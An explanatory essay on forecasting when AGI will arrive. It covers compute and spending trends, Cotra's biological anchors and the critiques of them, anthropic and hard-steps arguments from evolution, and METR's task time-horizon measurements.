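The cautious spending case is already out of date. In that case, the largest training run grows about 2,200-fold by 2036, but Epoch AI's trend passed that well before the end of 2026. The faster growth does not raise the forecast, though, because a large share of the trials have now happened and failed. If training runs grow another thousandfold by 2036, the same calculation from the end of 2026 gives about 6%.

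This version also implies, oddly, that if nobody beat the record for the largest training run, there would be no more trials and AGI would have no chance of arriving, however many smaller experiments researchers ran. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computing power used in AI research, but it is harder to measure and forecast.

### The case that this decade is special

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used to doubt forecasts of AGI in the near future because they seemed to make the classic mistake of believing that one's own time is special. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of *Situational Awareness*, he says he changed his mind when he began to spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute (computing power adjusted upwards for better algorithms) instead of over years. He expected effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of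 magnitude in the 2020s, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade under Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper computing. If each order of magnitude is equally likely to be enough for AGI, then AGI is as likely to arrive in the 2020s as in seven to ten decades at the older pace.

Aschenbrenner regards much of this growth as a one-time gain. Once companies have gone from spending a million dollars on a model to building a $100 billion cluster, their spending can grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers can also specialise their chips for AI only once. He is least sure about algorithms, but expects progress in them to slow when most suitable scientists already work on AI.

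The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel reached the same conclusion in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought limits on chips, power and the size of the economy would make that impossible after 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easy discoveries. If AGI has not arrived by then, he wrote, the yearly probability of its arrival "craters".

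*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, gives the most detailed account of the limits. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. Once that share has doubled, further growth requires new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power for AI would grow by roughly 50% a year. Electricity is another limit, because AI chips could use 4% of American supply by 2028, and ten times as many would need 40%.

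The supply of researchers is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can keep growing tenfold every four years for long. 80,000 Hours expects hiring to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can take over research work by then. It concludes that the yearly chance of AGI will drop substantially if AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived by about 2028 to 2032.

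How far the chance drops depends on the growth rate after the slowdown. In the earlier example, six orders of magnitude are left at the start of 2027 and effort grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030. The growth rate after that determines the median date.

| Growth in total effort from 2031 | Chance of success in 2031, if there has been none before | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Still 2.5-fold a year | 9.0% | 2034 |
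| 50% a year | 4.0% | End of 2038 |
| 4% a year | 0.4% | 2113 |

Patel's "craters" fits the last row. With the growth ASML's limit would allow, the annual chance falls only by about half, from 8.3% the year before, and the median slips by four or five years. In all three rows, just 27% of the probability falls in the four years up to 2030. A forecaster can accept that the present is the most likely time for AGI and still expect it to arrive later. Putting most of the probability in this decade also requires a reason to think few orders of magnitude remain.

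### Is growth slowing yet?

Forecasters have predicted this slowdown before. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that AI would have to turn away from its dominant strategy of using ever more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in leading training runs has instead grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The supply of chips for training runs is growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI found that the signs of this were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips.

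Training runs can grow faster than chip sales while the leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply.

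Longer training runs are another source of growth that must end. They have been lengthening about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Once they stop lengthening, fivefold annual growth would slow to about 3.6-fold. *Slowdown After 2028* independently estimates almost the same rate, 3.55-fold a year, for the growth of the largest training systems.

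Money may run short before chips do. Epoch AI put worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Even with better chips, that spending would have to more than double every year for computing power to grow fourfold a year. If spending doubled annually from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, which the economy could support only if its growth accelerated dramatically. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

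Construction time also adds delay. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning and use. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory four to five. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Builders can sometimes beat such schedules, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

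The leading companies' budgets showed no such slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth that the lead-time estimate used as OpenAI's trend. It also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The data support the claim that growth is unusually fast now and that parts of it cannot last, but the date of the slowdown is still a forecast.

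Epoch AI points out that progress would continue for a time even if spending stopped growing, because companies would keep adding chips and running experiments. In the worked example, if yearly effort has been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stays at its latest level, the probability added each year falls from 6.6 percentage points to 3.4 in the first year after growth stops, 1.2 in the fifth and 0.6 in the tenth.

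### If the missing input is an idea

All of this assumes that progress toward AGI is proportional to the logarithm of effort, for every kind of effort. But if AGI depends on an idea no one has had yet, a fivefold increase in computing power may bring it very little closer.

Patel makes a version of this objection. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, and found that they did not improve with practice as a new employee would. He saw no obvious way to give current models that ability. Ideas that look simple in hindsight can also take years to work out. For example, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through problems with checkable answers, more than a year after GPT-4.

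Wu's model of research supported the same conclusion, since more work on a handful of approaches cannot succeed if all of them are flawed. If fundamental ideas appear about once a decade regardless of spending, calendar years are a sensible unit for forecasts after all, and there is no particular reason to think superintelligence is most likely to arrive now.

However, spending affects how quickly new ideas are found. Epoch AI argues that companies with less computing power run fewer experiments, which makes new algorithms harder to find. 80,000 Hours notes that AI researchers have found a new way to drive progress every year or two, often just as an old one was running out, and expects this to continue as long as computing power and talent keep growing. It estimates that advances as fundamental as deep learning come about once every ten years. Nobody knows which kind of idea is missing,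 so it remains unclear how long finding it will take.

A missing idea would lower the forecast and change its shape. Suppose AGI needs enough computing power, and the chance of having reached it rises by 6.6 percentage points each year, as before. Suppose it also needs one idea that has a 5% chance of turning up each year, regardless of spending. The chance of first having both in a given year rises from 0.3% in the first year to 4.5% in the tenth. A later slowdown in computing power would also reduce the yearly chance of AGI by less, since researchers could still find the idea afterward. Patel's own forecast has this shape. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, two years after he expected rapid growth in computing power to end.

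### Old mathematical problems in 2026

Mathematics offers a test of calendar-year priors because the effort available for old problems suddenly increased in 2026. In January the mathematician Daniel Litt judged AI to be at about the level of a contest problem. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes that view as obsolete by May. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

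Two much more famous problems were solved next, both from the list of Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

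A calendar-year prior made this look very unlikely. Six of the Millennium problems were open at the start of 2026. If each had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, the rate Davidson took from AI Impacts' study of conjectures, the chance that at least two would be solved in one year was about 1 in 2,000. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000, so they weren't picked afterwards for having been solved, which would have made the calculation meaningless.

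The size of the Navier–Stokes effort explains much of the surprise. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents found the answer about 88 hours after the first of them started and produced some 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) on that problem. 80,000 Hours counts 300 tokens as a minute of human thought and estimates over a thousand years of thinking. At that rate, 130 billion tokens equal about 3,600 working years of 2,000 hours each.

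Nobody has counted the earlier human effort, but suppose it was 1,000 working years and six orders of magnitude of difficulty remained. The agents' 88 hours of work would then have multiplied the total effort by 4.6, and the log-uniform prior would give them an 11% chance of success. A forecaster who counted only the time since 2000, with the formula T/(T + t), would have given them about 1 chance in 2,600. Old problems may also have received less work than their age suggests. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), the computer scientist Henry Yuen recalls spending a couple of years as a student on a problem related to one that OpenAI's AI solved in the summer of 2026.

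The case is weaker evidence that sheer effort made the difference. OpenAI launched the attempt after what it called a step change in its model's performance, and a thousand years of thinking by an older model might have achieved nothing. The company had also heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and who deserves credit is disputed. The agents worked on all the open Millennium problems and used well over half of their 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, but the company announced a solution to only one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also took a mathematician's guidance. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis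 passes independent checks* (2026).

We also can't tell from these proofs how many orders of magnitude lie between current AI and AGI. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on mathematics by rewarding correct answers. Much other work can't be checked this way, and 80,000 Hours discusses sceptics who therefore expect AI to stay poor at it.

Following the growth of inputs closely did not make it easy to predict when the mathematical results would come, either. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article's author predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, AI had solved nearly all of the problems.

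## Measuring difficulty in computing power

Unlike calendar years or researcher-years, computing power might give a forecaster a natural place to begin or end a range of difficulties, because the human brain is already a general intelligence. Scientists can roughly estimate how much computation a brain performs and how much evolution took to produce one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, used such estimates to build a prior over the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer) needed to train transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* is an illustrated guide to her draft report.

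Cotra asked when some project could afford to train a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer depends on how much computing power the training would take with 2020 algorithms and when anyone could pay for it.

### The anchors

Cotra's lowest estimate, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation one human brain performs from birth to age 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, the total is about 10^24 FLOP. Her median for this anchor is 10^28 FLOP, partly because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also argued that if so little computing power were enough, systems on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, would probably have been transformative already.

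The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestral animals were alive at any moment and that the average one computed as much per second as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her median estimate of the total is 10^41 FLOP, or about 3,000 FLOP per second for each animal over a billion years.

Three neural network anchors lie between these extremes. They are based on the assumption that the model performs about as much computation in each "subjective second" as a brain does in one second. A subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The total training computation is the computation per subjective second multiplied by the number of subjective seconds of training.

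The amount of training depends on the size of the model and on the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for a model that runs a company. Cotra's short horizons go up to about 17 minutes, her medium horizons up to 12 days and her long horizons up to 32 years. She considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

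The genome anchor also assumes brain-like processing power and a long horizon, but gives the model only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median training cost in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
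| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All the anchors are far too low | Higher | 10% |

If all of each anchor's weight is placed at its median, the middle of the distribution is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, used about 10^23 FLOP, a gap of roughly 11.5 orders of magnitude.

### From FLOP to a date

Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year and close the gap in 29 years.

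Her full model also included a faster rise in spending before 2025 and the limits on later growth. It gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid seeming too precise. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her aggressive assumptions gave a median of 2040 and her conservative ones 2090, and the chance by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%.

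### What failed training runs rule out

A training run that does not produce transformative AI rules out difficulties up to the amount of compute it used. Later runs use better algorithms, so a forecaster has to convert their compute into the amount that 2020 algorithms would need for the same result. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Training compute has grown 10,000-fold since 2020, and six years of algorithmic progress at that rate add a further factor of about 700, so the largest runs of 2026 are equivalent to roughly 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

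If each anchor is placed at its median, seven orders of magnitude of scaling have eliminated only the lifetime anchor, which had 5% of the probability. The next four orders of magnitude would test the short-horizon and genome anchors, which now have a combined 26%. If both failed, the medium-horizon anchor's probability would rise to 43%, from its original 30%.

The real anchors are wide, overlapping distributions, so failure at 10^30 also removes probability from the lower ends of the others. A run may also be judged a failure too soon, because companies need time to put a model to work, so a model that exists today could still turn out to be transformative.

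### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested a way to form a prior without studying brains. He asked how likely it is that researchers in 2020 could soon have built transformative AI with the ideas they already had, if everyone's computing power had suddenly increased a trillionfold.

Twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3 is 10^35 FLOP. This is just past Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, so her weights imply an answer of about 60%. The table spreads each of three possible answers evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude and then removes the first seven.

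| Chance that twelve would be enough | Probability in each order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude to an even chance, from 2020 | Chance in the next two, after seven have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5% | 6.7 | 32% |
| 60% | 5% | 10 | 15% |
| 30% | 2.5% | More than 12 | 6% |

At the recent pace of progress, two orders of magnitude take about two years, so two forecasters can agree on every trend in computing and still differ fivefold in their forecasts for the near future. The failure to build superintelligence so far should also change estimates of how much computing power it requires. Someone who started out 90% sure that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough should now be 79% sure.

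Kokotajlo's distribution was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, traced much of the difference to horizon length, meaning how long each training task lasts. Kokotajlo thought developers could train a model mostly on short tasks and add a little training on long ones. He suggested 100 trillion predictions of the next moment, followed by 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds. If each prediction covers one second, the long tasks only double the total training time. Making all 100 trillion examples a million seconds long would multiply it by a million.

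By then Cotra broadly agreed. She thought the most likely route was language models trained on short tasks, plus a good deal of tinkering, and preferred to ask how many more jumps in scale like those between GPT models it would take. She expected somewhat more scaling and tinkering than Kokotajlo did, because models were still poor at learning from new material in a conversation and easy to fool with hostile inputs.

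Ege Erdil, the third participant, was more doubtful of the whole approach. He gave only even odds that people would later judge a compute-based model to have captured most of what mattered. Otherwise, he expected a much longer wait for AGI, because he saw no other clear path to it. Cotra replied that one could reasonably have been undecided at first between "more computing power makes AI steadily more interesting" and "AI stays uninteresting until someone has a deep insight", but that the record since then strongly favoured the first.

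### Barnett's lower estimate

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, centred his distribution for the required computing power on 10^32 FLOP, assuming 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He had previously published a model that peaked near 10^35 FLOP. A critic objected that the model assumed AI would learn mainly by imitating people, which struck the critic as very inefficient. Barnett answered that the model was an upper bound and that his own estimate was already a few orders of magnitude lower.

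He checked the figure against recent progress. GPT-4 had used about 10^25 FLOP, and he estimated that it improved on GPT-3 by about three orders of magnitude, counting better algorithms. His median was therefore a little over two more jumps of that size away. The critic thought four orders of magnitude in total was a reasonable guess.

Barnett's median is 300 times lower than the middle of Cotra's distribution, but his figure assumes 2023 algorithms and hers assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, his 10^32 FLOP is equivalent to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which reduces the gap to about elevenfold. The failures since 2023 have changed his forecast little. The largest runs of 2026 are equivalent to roughly 3 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, which rules out the lowest 12% of his distribution and raises its median by less than half an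 order of magnitude.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks biology is the wrong place to look for any of these numbers. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay written as imagined conversations, starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated from studies of the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to match that speed by around 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but AI was nowhere near human level.

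In Yudkowsky's view, a forecaster needs to know how fast computing power is growing, how fast people are learning to build AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had data only on the first. The brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but this is little evidence of how much a design that engineers have not yet invented would need.

Yudkowsky compares the method to forecasting AGI from electricity use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of steps per second in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate slow parallel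 work, but the reverse is not generally possible. He is therefore confident that a good enough designer could match the brain with less computation.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that this misreads the report's purpose. Cotra had estimated when one very expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. By then, somebody would plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one, so the estimate works as a soft upper bound even if the first transformative AI does not resemble a brain. Karnofsky said he would take the brain's 20 watts seriously as a basis for forecasts if AI had steadily improved as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought computation had roughly that kind of record.

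This kind of upper bound fails if the method it assumes wouldn't work with any amount of computing power. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and expected the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design, with decades of improvements, was a strong contender. Evidence since then favours Karnofsky's view on this point. The leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks and are far more capable than GPT-4, though developers have added new kinds of training.

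A reader of Karnofsky's reply worried instead that suitable training data might run short before computing power did. Another reader answered that companies could buy data. For a tenth of the cost of a $10 billion training run, a company could hire 2,000 professionals to produce it for five years at $100,000 a year each. This approach works better for tasks that people can write down and grade than for those that take years to play out.

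Karnofsky's defence creates a problem for Cotra's report, which also gave a median. An upper bound of 10^41 FLOP does not indicate which lower difficulty is most likely. Cotra used judgment to get from the bound to a central estimate. She thought that other routes to AI made her dates too late, that obstacles such as missing data and regulation made them too early, and that the two roughly balanced. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against that step.

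### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's review finds that Cotra correctly predicted that AI would improve mainly through more computing power, and that she came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold that she and Davidson, in a later version of the model, had expected.

Nearly all of that error came from algorithms, whose efficiency rose by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra had assumed. She had relied mainly on the same OpenAI study of ImageNet as Davidson, which implied an improvement of about 70% a year. She then lowered the rate because researchers can optimise for a narrow test more easily than for a transformative task that nobody has achieved. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. ImageNet was an easy task with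 few improvements left. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

The effect on dates is easy to reproduce with the gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's distribution.

| Inputs | Growth in computing power for training | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
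| As expected | 2.8-fold a year | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 21 |
| Computing power corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 17 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3.0-fold | 8.3-fold | 12 |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 11 |

Counting from 2020, the last row gives 2031. Davidson's version, published in 2023, allowed for AI speeding up its own development and had a median of 2043. John Crox reran it with Epoch AI's newer data and got 2030.

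These corrections concern the growth of effort and do not change the estimated difficulty. The new date still depends on the requirement being 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which neither the growth data nor the rerun tests.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* raises a doubt about the estimate of how much computing power is required. Cotra estimated that the technology of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Over twenty years, better algorithms would improve efficiency by 2.3 orders of magnitude at the 30% annual rate Cotra expected, but by 9.5 at 200%, so an estimate that does not depend on the year could be very far off.

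Cotra's model also used single best guesses for important growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed this out in an earlier critique and concluded that the forecast was overconfident. Cotra's difficulty prior covered thirteen orders of magnitude, yet her final forecast put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those that now look typical.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Alexander is still too generous to the method. If someone multiplies five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. This cancelling doesn't help when one of the guesses has no connection with reality. Alexander had observed that removing the lowest and highest anchors barely changes the date, because they cancel out. The essay compares this to an economist's growth forecast that looks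 sensible only because a 10% chance of the Second Coming offsets a 10% chance of helpful aliens. A prime minister who saw that the forecast included those scenarios would start to doubt the other 80% of it too.

The comparison is unfair to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which at least measure something real. But the complaint about cancellation is sound, because the fact that an average agrees with its middle value is no evidence that either is correct.

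The same essay disputes Alexander's view that the paradigm has not changed. In 2024 developers began making large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering, which Cotra's model did not measure. The essay estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for many more orders of magnitude.

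### Evolution as an upper limit

The evolution anchor is the closest thing in Cotra's report to a maximum difficulty. If the blind process of evolution produced human intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, engineers who repeated it on computers should not need more. Today's largest training runs use about 10^27 FLOP, so rerunning evolution would take 14 orders of magnitude more computing power, and better learning algorithms would do little to reduce that. Closing the gap would take 25 years if computing power grew 3.6-fold a year and about 80 years if it grew 50% a year.

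The figure also leaves out the computing power needed to simulate the animals' environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that nobody knows how detailed that environment must be before natural selection favours intelligence. On the other hand, engineers could select for intelligence directly, which evolution never did, and might need far fewer generations.

Luck could matter much more than either. The 10^41 FLOP figure covers one successful run of Earth's history. If only one Earth-like planet in a million ever produces human-level intelligence, engineers would need a million runs on average, or 10^47 FLOP in total. At one planet in 10^20, they would need 10^61 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people can infer anything about the failures from human existence.

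### Reasoning from our own existence

The answer depends on a disputed rule. Suppose the universe has ten billion Earth-like planets, and two hypotheses start out equally likely. Under the first, intelligence is easy to evolve, and one planet in ten produces observers. Under the second, it is hard to evolve, and one in a million does.

| Rule | What our existence implies | Odds in favour of "easy" |
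|---|---|---|
| Treat Earth as a randomly chosen planet | A random planet is 100,000 times as likely to have observers if intelligence is easy | 100,000 to 1 |
| Self-sampling assumption: treat ourselves as randomly chosen from the observers who exist | Observers exist either way, and all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication assumption: favour hypotheses on which more observers exist | There are 100,000 times as many observers if intelligence is easy | 100,000 to 1 |

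The first rule ignores the selection effect that nobody could have made the observation from an empty planet. The self-sampling assumption takes this effect into account and leaves the odds unchanged, but that result depends on the size of the universe. With only 100,000 planets, there would be about a 10% chance of any observers under the hard hypothesis, and our existence would favour the easy hypothesis by about ten to one.

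The self-indication assumption restores the evolutionary argument but creates another problem. In a passage quoted in an online discussion, Shulman and Bostrom note that under this assumption, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. A participant in the discussion replied that the fault lies in careless use of infinity. The dispute remains open, so a forecaster who wants to use evolution to limit estimates of AI's difficulty has to take a side or find evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect.

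Other intelligent animals may provide such evidence, because people's existence depended on their own ancestors but not on clever octopuses or crows. In a set of slides, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved considerable intelligence from a common ancestor resembling a flatworm. Getting from that ancestor to a crow or an octopus therefore looks fairly easy. But the step from there to human intelligence may still have been very lucky, or the ancestor may have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

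### The timing of evolution's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter used the time evolution took on Earth to estimate how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) describes his argument. Intelligence took a few billion years to appear on Earth, roughly comparable to the lifetime of the Sun, though there is no biological reason for the two to match. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, people should have appeared much earlier. If it typically takes far longer, the star dies first on nearly every planet, and in the rare exceptions intelligence evolves at some point within the star's lifetime, as it did on Earth. Carter concluded that evolution had to pass one or two "hard steps".

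In his *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a hard step is a necessary random event whose average waiting time is much longer than the time available. If a planet stays habitable for a time T and needs n hard steps in sequence, with average waits τ1 to τn, then:

chance of completing all the steps ≈ T^n / (n! × τ1 × τ2 × … × τn)

On planets that succeed, the last of n hard steps comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time. With one hard step, success is equally likely at any moment in that period, so it comes halfway through on average.

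The date of success is therefore a clue to the number of hard steps. If the available time is the Sun's whole lifetime of about ten billion years, people appeared nearly halfway through, which fits one step. If instead life has had four billion years so far and Earth will become too hot in another 0.8 billion, people appeared five-sixths of the way through, which fits five steps.

The waiting times do not appear in n/(n + 1), so the date is almost no evidence of how hard the steps were. With five steps that each take ten times the available time on average, one planet in 12 million succeeds. If each takes a thousand times the available time, the chance is ten billion times smaller, but the successful planets have the same average timeline. A step may also have come late for a reason other than luck, for example because large animals had to wait for more oxygen.

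Timing is more useful for a step that happened quickly. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated around seven million years ago. If the step from ape to human intelligence was hard, and Earth had a billion habitable years left, the step was equally likely to come at any time in those billion years, so the chance of it coming within the first seven million was 0.7%. Its early arrival is good evidence that it was not hard, provided that no earlier animal had been in a position to take the same step.

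Many other candidate hard steps would not matter to engineers. The origin of life might have been extraordinarily unlikely, but a company training a neural network does not have to repeat it. The evolutionary limit is most vulnerable to luck in the origin of the nervous system that octopuses, crows and people all inherited. That happened only once in their shared ancestry, so comparing these animals cannot show how lucky it was.

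## What partial progress says about the difficulty that remains

The isolated forecaster in Davidson's thought experiment learned each year only whether anyone had built AGI. A forecaster who can watch AI improve has better evidence. Suppose a crew is digging a tunnel through a mountain. If we know only that the crew hasn't broken through yet, we can do no better than a formula based on elapsed time, but once we learn that it has dug 900 metres of a 1,000-metre tunnel, at ten metres a day, we can ignore the formula and predict ten more days.

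Predicting an arrival date from partial progress requires a measure of progress that rises at a steady rate and a known finishing point. AI research has a candidate for the measure, but nobody agrees on the finishing point. Forecasters therefore still don't know how much difficulty remains, like a tunnel crew that knows how far it has dug but not how thick the mountain is.

### Task length as a measure of progress

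METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured this way, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic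 curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, such a curve on a logarithmic time scale has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, that chance is one-half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

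Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unsupervised for two hours. The even odds of success at that length apply to the tasks as a group, and the odds on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and it always completed about a third of the tasks near that length, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. A thousand people could solve a thousand one-hour problems at once, so those problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task.

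In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Growth used to be slower. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin gives a doubling time of seven months up to mid-2024 and four months after that.

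### From 27 hours to a date

If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, then:

months until the horizon reaches H = d × log₂(H/h)

H is the horizon that AI would need to take over some kind of work completely, such as AI research. Nobody knows its value. If it is 167 hours, or one working month, getting there from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months. If AI must instead be able to complete projects that would take one person a century, or 200,000 working hours, getting there takes 12.9 doublings, or 46 months, which is still under four years.

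A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year, so each order of magnitude in the required horizon, H, adds one year to the forecast. If H is uncertain by three orders of magnitude, the date is uncertain by about three years. A log-uniform prior over H between these two values makes every date from 9 to 46 months away equally likely.

The forecasts based only on failure were far less definite. At the end of 2026, the Pareto distribution with shape 1 gives AGI about a 5% chance of arriving within four years. All the extra confidence comes from assuming that the trend will continue and that horizons on METR's tasks measure the ability that matters.

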